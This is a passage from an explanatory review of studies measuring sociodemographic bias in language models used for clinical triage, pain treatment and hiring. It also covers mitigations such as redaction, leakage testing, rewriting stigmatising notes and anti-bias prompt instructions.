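Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, found a similar pattern in another specialty. Ten models answered four questions about 100 invented patients with digestive complaints, each presented in 34 versions. The odds that a model recommended mental health care were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for patients with no demographic description, and about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients, unemployed patients and Black transgender women. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by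 the chance that it doesn't. If a model referred 20% of patients with no demographic description, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean it referred about 29% of Black unhoused patients. Some of the extra referrals may be defensible, because losing a home or a job strains people's mental health. The case for one is probably weaker when the only new fact about a patient with bowel symptoms is that she is transgender.

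### Almost no differences in pain treatment

In November 2026, Young and Matthews found very little bias in a large test of pain treatment. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings. All 24 configurations assessed six short cases that the researchers had drafted with an AI model, and 17 of the configurations also assessed 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier test, Q-Pain. The patient was a man or a woman of one of four races, conveyed through a label or a name. The models scored the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, a strong painkiller such as morphine. On the Q-Pain cases, they also chose a low or a high dose.

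The researchers compared each group with white men on the same cases, which gave 1,386 comparisons. In a set that large, some differences will look real by chance. Twenty-five comparisons crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance before the researchers corrected for this, and none did afterward.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so the researchers also tested for equivalence. They chose a margin, such as one point on the pain scale, and counted two groups as equivalent only if the whole range of plausible differences fell inside it. Every comparison of pain scores showed equivalence within a margin of one point, and 237 of the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases showed it within a quarter of a point.

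The opioid results were less precise. On the Q-Pain cases, 170 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid passed at a margin of five percentage points, and all 238 passed only at a margin of 16.3 points. The audit therefore rules out very large differences in opioid offers, but a gap of several percentage points could remain in some models.

With a less strict correction, applied separately to each configuration's results, six differences remained statistically significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men.

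The choice of cases may have hidden some bias. The clinician's recommended answer to all 50 Q-Pain cases is to offer the opioid at the low dose, so a model should never refuse. Nine of the 17 configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. A model that offers the drug to nearly everyone has little opportunity to discriminate, but it might do so in closer cases. However, Young and Matthews also cite a study by an unrelated team that gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases. The team varied the patient's race and sex and found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

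### Why the results differ

The two studies probably reached different results mainly because they looked at different groups and decisions. Omar and colleagues found the largest differences by housing, sexual orientation and gender identity when models decided on mental health assessments. Young and Matthews tested only race and sex and asked nothing about mental health. The two studies' findings on race are fairly close. Omar and colleagues found a small shift towards urgent care for Black patients, and the few differences that stood out in Young and Matthews' pain audit also gave Black patients more care. Lee and colleagues' triage test, where some models put white men last or joint last, fits this pattern.

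Results can differ between tasks even when the same researchers run the tests. In an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, changing the patient's gender changed the answers of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. Some of those changes may reflect instability rather than bias, but a model that treats men's and women's pain alike may still triage men and women differently.

The two studies also differed in how small an effect they could detect. Omar and colleagues averaged over hundreds of cases and nine models, so they could detect a shift of 0.015 in urgency, or 15 patients in 1,000. The pain audit assessed each configuration separately, on at most 50 cases, which is too few to distinguish a shift that small in opioid decisions from noise. The results therefore don't contradict each other on this point. A shift of 15 in 1,000 would affect many people if a tool served a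 whole country, but the same tool could easily have larger problems.

How the researchers signalled race explains less. Both studies used labels, and Young and Matthews found almost no effect even with labels. The small shift they found in favour of Black patients was more consistent with labels than with names. With labels, 15 of 17 configurations scored Black patients' pain higher on average, compared with 12 of 17 with names. They suggest that providers' later training has taught models to respond more cautiously when a prompt states someone's race, but they didn't test this.

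Newer models may also be less biased on some tasks. When other researchers created the Q-Pain cases in 2021, they tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which lacked the later training that current models receive, and found differences in treatment between groups. By 2026, models given the same cases showed almost no such differences. But Levartovsky and colleagues still found unequal mental health referrals in June 2025, and the pain audit included several models from about that time. A newer model may therefore still show the kinds of bias that Omar and colleagues found.

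### Judging models by what happened to patients

For a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas took real emergency records from two US hospitals and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later got worse, so the researchers didn't have to decide for themselves what a model should have answered. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that three open-source models had to choose who should go first, and that with neutral records all three picked the sicker patient well over half the time.

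The researchers then added a detail to the record and counted how often the model switched away from the patient who would get worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Homelessness, substance use and age also lowered the priority of sicker patients, according to Young and Matthews, and stigmatising wording made the effect worse. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

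A developer who tested these three models only by swapping race or insurance would have found little wrong with them. The triage tool's tests should therefore also cover psychiatric history, drug use, housing and the number of previous visits, all of which are common in emergency records.

This is stronger evidence than a flip rate, because the patient who lost priority did get worse. But Alexander describes adding the detail only to that patient's record, which leaves open whether it makes the model less accurate overall. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that considers visits will make some of these errors and could still be right more often overall. A developer who repeats the test should also add each detail to the other patient's record, then check whether the model becomes more or less accurate across all the pairs.

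The result for homelessness also seems to conflict with the findings of Omar and colleagues, in which models rated unhoused patients as slightly more urgent. This is possibly because those models rated each patient alone, while Jarrett and colleagues had two patients compete for the same place. The two studies also used different models and cases, so the cause is uncertain. A triage tool that will sort a queue needs to be tested on cases in which patients compete.

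### When the explanation changes

The text that a triage tool writes for the nurse needs separate testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested both the answers and the explanations of six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Adding the opening changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. GPT-4o mini then compared the explanations and flagged 3,128 cases of unsupported reasoning about the patient's group. It classed 24 of these as clinically dangerous and most of the rest as misleading.

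Both figures probably overstate the bias. The added openings clashed with some questions, so one patient was described as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman. The researchers did not report how often answers change by chance, so some of the changed answers may be noise. No clinician checked the flags, and some look like false alarms. For example, GPT-4o mini flagged an explanation that suggested a tumour because it might reflect a stereotype about white men.

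The study is more useful for comparing models. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, gave the most accurate answers and changed them least, but its explanations averaged 3.68 flags per question. A version of DeepSeek R1 changed its answers more often, but its explanations averaged 1.81 flags. A developer who looked only at answers would have missed the difference in explanations.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, rewrote medical questions so that only the patient's pronouns differed, which gave about 23,000 items for each of "he", "she" and "they", and asked GPT-4.1 to explain its reasoning. A program scored how similar the explanations were, with scores near 1 for the same meaning, and the averages were about 0.85. The researchers read a sample of the least similar pairs and found that the model sometimes stressed a different symptom, changed the order of steps or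 left one out, even when the diagnosis stayed the same. They reported no score for two explanations of an identical question, so some of the difference is probably ordinary variation. The developer can measure that variation by running the same record twice, and then have clinicians read the most different pairs without knowing which patient each explanation was for.

### Invented cases and real ones

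Most of this evidence comes from invented patient cases, which make it easy to hold everything constant except the trait being tested but are shorter and tidier than real notes. Cases written by an AI model can also contain that model's stereotypes.

| Test | Cases | What the researchers compared answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, 2024 | 500 invented | The same case with no description |
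| Omar and colleagues, 2025 | 500 real, 500 invented | The same case with no description, and doctors' judgements |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 100 invented | The same case with no description |
| Young and Matthews | 56 invented, 50 of them by a clinician | The same case with a white man |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | 150 exam questions | The same question with no description |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 2,000 medical questions, with variations | The same question with other pronouns |
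| Lee and colleagues | About 200 real emergency cases | The same case with another sex or race |
| Rickman | 617 real care records | The same record with the other sex |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Real records from two hospitals | Which patient later got worse |

Outcomes aren't a perfect standard either, because treatment affects them. A very sick patient who was treated at once may never have got worse, and the records would then suggest that staff were wrong to see that patient first. If doctors admit one group to intensive care less readily than another, counting admissions will understate how ill that group was. A developer could use several outcomes, such as death, emergency surgery and intensive care, and have clinicians review cases where they conflict.

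### The developer's first decision: which model

In the pain audit, the choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's race or sex did. On the Q-Pain cases, the share of answers that gave a white man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. The largest difference between groups within any one configuration was 9.7 percentage points. The table gives results for seven of the 17 configurations, with race and sex stated in the prompt.

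| Model | White men offered an opioid | White men given the high dose | Largest group difference in pain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed | 74% | 6% | 0.05 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | 97% | 11% | 0.15 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% | 0.05 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | 0.07 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | 0.09 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 53% | 0.10 points |
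| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | 0.02 points |

Reasoning settings also affected the results. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often, but it gave no usable answer to 46 of 3,120 requests because reasoning used up its whole length allowance. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B recommended the high dose 16 to 19 points less often at high reasoning effort than at low.

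Even the same model can behave differently from one supplier to another. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on the researchers' own computer gave white men the high dose 6% of the time, while an uncompressed copy accessed through an API did so 31% of the time. The pain scores barely differed. The software and prompt layout also differed between the two copies, so compression may not be the cause. Either way, a developer can't rely on a test of another supplier's copy of the model.

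The choice of model can also determine whether any group difference appears. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, compared summaries of male and female versions of real care records. Llama 3 summarized the two versions alike, but Gemma did not. In one case, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. Given the same record with a woman's name, it described her as independent despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the second summary could reasonably offer less help.

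Different models can have opposite biases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two otherwise identical ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. Chatbots from Western companies tended to choose the rural child, while those from Chinese companies tended to choose the urban one. The chatbots agreed much more about income, picking the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions. That agreement isn't clearly a bias, because poverty is a well-established risk factor for childhood obesity.

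A model's size and description are poor guides to how it will behave. Omar and colleagues found bias in large and small models, and in both open and commercial ones. Medical training isn't a reliable guide either. Of the six models Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tested, the two medical ones had the best and worst results. MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of questions correctly and changed its answer on 16.0%, while OpenBioLLM 8B answered 55.0% correctly and changed its answer on 59.3%. These rates of change seem to count any question where at least one description changed the answer, so they aren't comparable with the overall figure of 20.3%. MedGemma is also more than three times as large as OpenBioLLM, so the comparison can't show how much the medical training contributed. Even when a product combines several models, someone still has to choose which ones to include.

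### Equal treatment can still be bad treatment

Llama 3.2 3B had the smallest group differences in pain scores. On the six cases that Young and Matthews drafted, it gave every patient with the same condition the same score, whatever their race or sex. But it matched the clinician's full answer to the Q-Pain cases only 5% of the time, mostly because it chose the high dose for almost everyone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without reasoning matched the clinician's full answer 85% of the time, although it had one of the larger differences in pain scores, 0.15 points in favour of Black men.

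The clinician's answer is one person's view and not a standard of care, so these percentages don't prove that DeepSeek is the safer model. They do show why a developer has to measure quality separately from bias. A triage program that gave every patient level 3 would be useless, but it would pass three of the four common tests of bias. Its flip rate would be zero, it would mark the same share of each group urgent (0%), and it would catch the same share of urgent patients in each group (also 0%).

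Differences between models can also lead to different treatment for different groups of patients. Suppose one hospital in a city serves mostly Black patients and another serves mostly white patients, and they buy tools built on different models. Even if each tool treats all patients within its own hospital alike, one may recommend much stronger painkillers than the other. Black and white patients across the city will then get different treatment, and neither hospital's bias test will detect it. A company that sells to several hospitals should check that its tool makes similar recommendations at all of them, particularly if it offers a cheaper version with a smaller model.

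### Comparing candidates on the developer's own cases

The developer should test each candidate model as the product will run it, with the same reasoning setting and supplier. Cost is rarely a reason to skip this. Young and Matthews sent 3,120 requests to each of 12 configurations through one commercial service and paid between $0.07 and $6.81 per configuration. Testing with full hospital records would cost more because they are longer.

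The cases should come from the hospitals' past records and include both patients who could safely wait and patients who couldn't. If the right answer is always the same, as in Q-Pain, a model can score well by giving it every time. The developer should also look for lines that reveal the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers, so group differences could hardly appear. If real records contain such a line, the developer should test with and without it.

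Testers also need to choose names carefully, because a single name can skew the results. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of nearly every other group higher than that of white men. Most of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker, which received lower scores than any other name in the test. If it had been the only white man's name, the researchers might have reported a bias against white men.

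It makes sense for the developer to first reject any model that misses more than a set share of urgent patients in any group, then compare group differences among the models that remain. Before seeing the results, the developer should decide how large a difference it would accept, and it should require the whole range of plausible differences to fall within that limit. Otherwise, a model could pass just because its test was too small to find a significant difference.

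The winning model then needs a second test on new cases, because it may have had the smallest measured difference by chance. Suppose ten candidates all favour one group by four percentage points, and each measurement has a standard error of three points. If the errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one candidate will show a difference of less than one point. The developer would probably choose that model, and would need the new cases to discover that it is as biased as the others.

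## Removing or rewriting personal details before the model reads them

After choosing a model, the triage tool's developer can change what the model reads. The simplest correction is redaction, which means deleting the patient's name, race and other group labels before the record goes to the API. The software can easily leave separate fields out of the prompt. Free text takes more care, because a program that deletes the word "black" from nurses' notes will also delete it from "black stool", a sign of internal bleeding.

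### When deletion works

A model can't respond to a label that isn't in its input. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the triage audit mentioned earlier, tested this kind of redaction on 9,346 cases built from real emergency records at a Boston hospital. Each case had a male and a female version that differed only in the patient's gender and invented first name. Five models assigned urgency levels at temperature 0, once from the full case and once from a redacted one. Redaction removed the name, age and gender and replaced "he" or "she" with "they".

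| Model | Level differed between the two versions (full → redacted) | Times the woman got the less urgent level for each time the man did | Same level as the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% → 0.5% | 1.34 → 1.22 | 44.3% → 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% → 4.8% | 1.11 → 0.99 | 37.4% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% → 11.9% | 2.15 → 1.00 | 36.4% → 31.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% → 13.5% | 0.92 → 0.93 | 35.0% → 32.8% |
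| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% → 63.5% | 0.92 → 0.99 | 35.2% → 26.7% |

Redaction should have made the two versions of each case identical, so the remaining differences probably came from instability in the models' answers, not bias. Gemini's 0.5% is close to the 0.4% that Young and Matthews measured when they ran 500 cases through it twice. Its remaining ratio of 1.22 is based on fewer than 50 cases, too few to mean much. Nemotron gave different answers to the same redacted text more than half the time, perhaps because redaction left it with less information.

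With the full record, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. After redaction, both got it equally often. The remaining flips were noise, so the flip rate hardly changed, and a developer who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that redaction had failed.

It also reduced accuracy somewhat. Every model's agreement with the nurses fell, by 0.9 to 8.5 percentage points, and some of that loss probably comes from deleting age. In a follow-up, Young and Matthews kept the age in, and DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They suspect that age, perhaps combined with clinical details, brought the bias back. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the design, because both versions of a case gave the same age. An unintended difference in the text, or in when the two versions were run, could also explain the ratio.

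### What the model loses

Lee and colleagues consider it reasonable to hide both sex and race from a triage model, since neither should affect a patient's priority, but they add that other clinical tasks need this information, especially sex. Their argument is convincing for race, but hiding sex goes too far because the tool could no longer weigh the risk of an ectopic pregnancy.

Removing gender can make models less accurate even where gender seems irrelevant. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded every case that contained a word from a long list, such as "pregnant", "prostate" or "menopause". GPT-4o then rewrote the remaining cases without gender, and five models decided whether each patient needed to see a clinician in person. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to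 88.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 76.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Physicians' accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.0% on the original cases to 91.6% on the rewritten ones.

Accuracy probably didn't fall mainly because information was missing, since it fell nearly as far when GPT-4o swapped the patient's gender and removed nothing (to 89.6% for GPT-4o and 79.1% for Qwen). Some small change that GPT-4o made while rewriting may have affected the models' answers. The developer can reduce this risk by redacting with ordinary code that leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but still needs to measure accuracy again.

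A model may also guess the missing detail. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, gave four models 50 clinician-written cases that didn't mention the patient's sex. When the models had to choose, they called every cardiology and urology patient male and every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female. When they could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always did, but DeepSeek declined only 58% of the time. The cases covered 44 specialties, so each specialty had only one or two. A forced guess also doesn't prove that a model assumes a sex when nobody asks. But the results do mean that redacting a record doesn't necessarily make it neutral to the model.

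### What redacted text still reveals

Deleting explicit labels, such as a patient's race, leaves other details that correlate with them. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed racial terms from nursing notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. They then trained simple programs to guess from the edited notes whether each patient was Black or white. The best program had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white patient, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

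Some clues were illnesses more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and high blood pressure. Others reflected what nurses chose to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, possibly because staff miss skin changes on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. When the researchers deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race, the Boston score fell only to 0.73.

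People can't see most of the clues to race that remain in redacted notes. Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes each. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as pure guesses. A hospital that asks a doctor to check whether redacted records hide race will therefore get false reassurance.

Résumés allow a more controlled test, because researchers can add one clue at a time. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications into one number, and 1 is perfect.) Gemini 3 Flash could identify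 ethnicity from languages alone. Its score for gender was 0.474 with languages only, then rose to 0.774, 0.861 and 0.980 as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added in turn.

Deleting the language field from a résumé would not reliably hide a candidate's ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language entry, and nine models still identified the candidate's ethnic or cultural group 75.7% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. The models were always right when the clues were explicit. When the clues were faint, the rate ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69.0% for another, so how much a redacted text reveals depends partly on which model reads it.

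The evidence is less clear on whether the models acted on what they could infer. Tan and colleagues found that résumés with clues suggesting a Chinese or Caucasian man tended to rank highest, and those suggesting a Malay or Indian woman lowest. In head-to-head comparisons, the average gap between the best and worst groups' win rates was about 6.5 percentage points. Chen and Xiao found no reliable effect on screening scores, and they put any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The two teams used different groups, clues and models. A proxy makes biased treatment possible, but the developer has to measure separately whether it happens.

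AI-written text can add new clues about a person's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple program still identified the gender of the original name with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o mini's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini's. The profiles were the same for men and women, so the models had created the difference. They tended to use the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) for women and other words for men. Accuracy in distinguishing German from Turkish names stayed near 50%, so this leak was specific to gender.

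The triage tool could create the same problem if it used a model to condense a long record and redacted the summary afterwards, so redaction should come first. Even then, the summary can contain clues to a patient's demographics. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple word-based program could infer demographic information from AI-written clinical summaries that seldom mentioned race. The likely clues were patients' other illnesses, social history, medications and patterns of care.

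### How to run a leakage test

A leakage test measures how much a redacted record still reveals about the patient's group. The developer takes past records for which it knows the group, redacts them exactly as the product would, and has a program guess the group. Leininger and colleagues used a program that weighs how often each word occurs and so shows which words give the group away. They also put all the résumés from each profile in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, details of particular profiles could have raised or lowered the program's score. A hospital should likewise keep all of a patient's records in the same set.

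Suppose the developer has 1,000 records, half from Black patients and half from white patients. It trains the program on 700 and tests it on the other 300, again half from each group. Random guessing would get about 150 right, and rarely fewer than 133 or more than 167. The developer also checks how often the tool's urgency level matches the clinicians' judgement. The numbers in this example are invented.

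| What the developer removes | Race guessed correctly | Urgency level matches clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 297 of 300 (99%) | 80% |
| Race and name | 222 of 300 (74%) | 80% |
| Also religion, language and neighbourhood | 198 of 300 (66%) | 80% |
| Also all diagnoses and medications | 165 of 300 (55%) | 62% |

It makes sense to stop removing details at the third row. Removing religion, language and neighbourhood reduces leakage without reducing accuracy. Removing diagnoses and medications as well brings the guesses within the range of chance, but it makes the tool much less accurate, which would harm sicker patients of every race.

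If a trained program can guess a person's group from the text, the information is still there, but a low score may only mean that the program was too simple. The developer should also ask the product's own model to guess, to see whether it recognises the group without special training. Neither test settles whether the tool is biased, because a model can treat people differently without recognising their group, as Tonneau and colleagues found with dialect.

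When clues remain, the developer should test their effect directly. If "Baptist" and "kosher" both occur in the notes, it can swap one for the other and see whether the urgency level changes. It should also use real records to compare how many urgent patients the tool identifies in each group. This comparison requires patients' race and sex, so the developer should keep those labels in a separate file that the model never sees instead of deleting them everywhere.

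### Removing only what the task doesn't need

The developer can redact selectively. For triage, it is reasonable to start by removing the patient's name, race, religion and insurance and keeping age and sex. This reduces accuracy only slightly, but it leaves any bias by age or sex in place. It also can't undo adjustments for race already in the patient's record, such as an eGFR calculated with the old formula.

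A more selective version would hide sex except for complaints where it matters medically. Emergency clinicians would have to write and maintain a list of those complaints, and any omission could withhold information that a patient's care depends on. Gourabathina and colleagues discarded cases using a list that covered pregnancy, reproductive organs, hormones and related conditions, which was adequate for their experiment. A triage tool that used the same list as a filter would hide the sex of most patients with chest pain, although heart disease is one of the conditions that doctors underdiagnose in women.

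In another design, the tool assesses each record twice. It first assigns an urgency level from a version without group details, then assigns another from the full record in a separate request, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The nurse sees a single level if the two match, and otherwise sees both, along with the detail that might explain the difference. Adding "woman, 25" to a record of abdominal pain should raise the urgency, but adding "Black" to a record of a sprained ankle shouldn't change it.

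This keeps the useful information and shows its effect, but it doubles the number of model calls and gives the nurse more to read. Many of the alerts will also be false. If a tool gives different levels to the same record 9% of the time and the department sees 200 patients a day, there will be about 18 false alerts a day. Running each assessment several times would reduce that number but require even more model calls.

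The developer might be tempted to skip the nurse and always use the more urgent of the two levels. That would protect some patients, but it would turn random variation into extra urgent cases and lengthen the queue for everyone. It would also preserve one kind of bias. If seeing a patient's sex raised the urgency of men's cases more often than women's, the rule would accept all of those increases. (Averaging answers over several group labels is a different method, which corrects the output.)

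### When the wording carries the bias

A record can bias a model without revealing any group, because clinicians sometimes write about patients in ways that discredit them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, studied this with invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain and has no confirming laboratory test. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each condition and then up to 21 stigmatising substitutions. These fell into three types:

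- Doubt questions what the patient reports, as in "claims" or "insists".
- Blame treats missed care as a personal failing, as in "noncompliant" or "refused".
- Maligning language insults or stereotypes the patient, as in "narcotic dependent".

Each note came in 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven substitutions of a single type, and five mixed the types, with up to 21 substitutions. The researchers combined each version with 128 descriptions of the patient that varied details such as name, age, gender and race. That made 1,920 queries per model and condition, and 69,120 in total. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

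The models chose one of four treatment plans, scored 0, 50, 50 or 100 from least to most care. For the patient with sickle cell pain, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a 4 mg dose of the strong opioid hydromorphone. All nine models shifted towards less care when the notes contained stigmatising language, but the size of the shift varied widely, and some models barely changed their decisions for some conditions. A single stigmatising sentence produced a significant shift, and more sentences produced larger ones. Language that cast doubt on the patient had the largest effect. The fibromyalgia case was the most affected, perhaps because there is no test result for a model to use if it discounts the patient's account.

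The wording mattered far more than the patient's race, gender, age or name, which fits the small racial differences in Young and Matthews' pain audit. A tool could therefore pass every label-swapping test and still recommend less care when a doctor's notes express dislike of the patient. If doctors write this way more often about some groups, redacting the labels will leave that disadvantage in place.

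The experiment has weaknesses. It used only one basic note per condition, so the result for fibromyalgia may be specific to that note. More care also isn't always better, particularly when the choice is between doses of an opioid. Some substitutions removed information, although the vital signs and test results stayed the same. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient has recently moved, has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop, and had difficulty getting to an appointment because of this. The stigmatising note keeps the move and the journey but records only that he "no-showed" for the appointment. The missing explanation, rather than the tone, may have caused part of the shift.

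### Can a model clean up the note?

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. One was to raise the model's reasoning setting so that it worked through the case at length before deciding. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and it helped less when the notes contained more stigmatising phrases. It barely reduced Gemini's bias on the most heavily stigmatised cirrhosis notes.

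The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then make its decision from the rewritten version. The model received definitions of the three types of language and instructions to remove all three, keep every relevant clinical fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than extra reasoning on the original note. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble identifying stigmatising language when asked to, yet still react to it when they make decisions.

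That explanation is plausible, and it resembles the earlier finding that models can seem unprejudiced when asked directly but still show bias when tested indirectly. Decision scores alone can't confirm it, though. Clinicians would need to read the rewritten notes and count the stigmatising phrases that remained. The instructions may also have limited the result. A rewriter that isn't allowed to add anything can change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it can't restore the reason the patient missed the appointment, so the rewritten note will be polite but still less favourable to the patient than the neutral original.

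Huang and colleagues didn't test a separate model as the rewriter, because they considered an extra filter largely impractical in real products. This seems too pessimistic. Having one model rewrite the note and then decide already takes two steps, so using a separate model for the rewrite needn't add another. It would mean vetting another supplier and letting it handle patient data, unless the developer ran a small model itself.

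A rewriter trained on pairs of stigmatising and neutral sentences from clinicians might recognise phrases that a general model misses. Huang and colleagues call for this kind of domain-specific training, but they want it built into the models themselves. The rewriter would also need access to the rest of the record to recover a missing reason, since a social worker might have noted there that the patient has no transport.

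Rewriting can also remove clinical information or change the style in ways that affect the model's accuracy. The stigmatising cirrhosis note calls the patient "irritable", which a rewriter might well delete as an insult, but in someone with liver failure, irritability can be an early sign that the disease is affecting the brain. When Gourabathina and colleagues added mild emphasis such as "really" and "very" to patients' messages, GPT-4o's accuracy across three decisions fell by 10.1 percentage points. A rewriter could accidentally cause a change in accuracy of that size.

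The developer can test a rewriter with three versions of each note: a neutral one, a stigmatising one and the rewriter's version of the stigmatising one. If their average care scores are N, S and R, the rewriter removes (R − S) / (N − S) of the bias. For example, if the scores were 70, 50 and 55, it would remove a quarter. The developer should also run neutral notes through the rewriter, since a good one would not change the model's decisions on them. Clinicians then need to compare the rewritten notes with the originals, because a rewriter could raise the score by deleting a refusal or a symptom that should have counted.

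## Telling the model to be fair, and asking it to reason first

The triage tool's developer can also leave the record unchanged and add an anti-bias instruction, which is text in the prompt that tells the model not to let a person's group affect its answer. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews used one that included the line "Do NOT let patient demographics influence your clinical judgment." An instruction costs almost nothing, and any API customer can add one. The record also keeps its useful details, so the tool can still consider an ectopic pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain.

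The drawback of an instruction is that the information the model is supposed to ignore is still in the input. Redaction removes the word "Black", for example, whereas an instruction only adds more text. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights and nothing else in the system enforces it, so whether the model follows it depends on its training, which the developer can't inspect.

Some fairness instructions require more of the model than others. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several for yes-or-no decisions. One forbids discrimination, another tells the model to ignore race and gender, and a third asks what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. To follow the third, the model has to predict how it would answer if the record omitted those details, while reading a record that includes them.

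### Early success in simple cases

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023), an early study from Anthropic, found that anti-bias instructions worked well. It tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to hire someone or grant credit, and varied the person's demographic details. Without anti-bias instructions, the model favoured some groups and disfavoured others in certain settings. The most effective instructions brought those differences close to zero, and the new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

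Tamkin and colleagues said they did not endorse automated decisions in the high-risk settings they studied. A language model wrote their scenarios, each only about a paragraph long. But a second study from 2023 used real résumés and also found that instructions were enough to remove bias by race and gender.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They took more than 100 real résumés of information technology workers, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

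- a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin's study, which also forbade favouring disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions, such as a job requirement that excludes some groups for no good reason
- a statement several paragraphs long about equal opportunity, which warned against favouring any race

With a simple prompt, the gaps between Black and white candidates were close to zero. The researchers then added job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The seven models chose Black candidates 2 to 12 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés, averaged over the four instructions. They also favoured women over men, usually by less. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced bias in the same direction.

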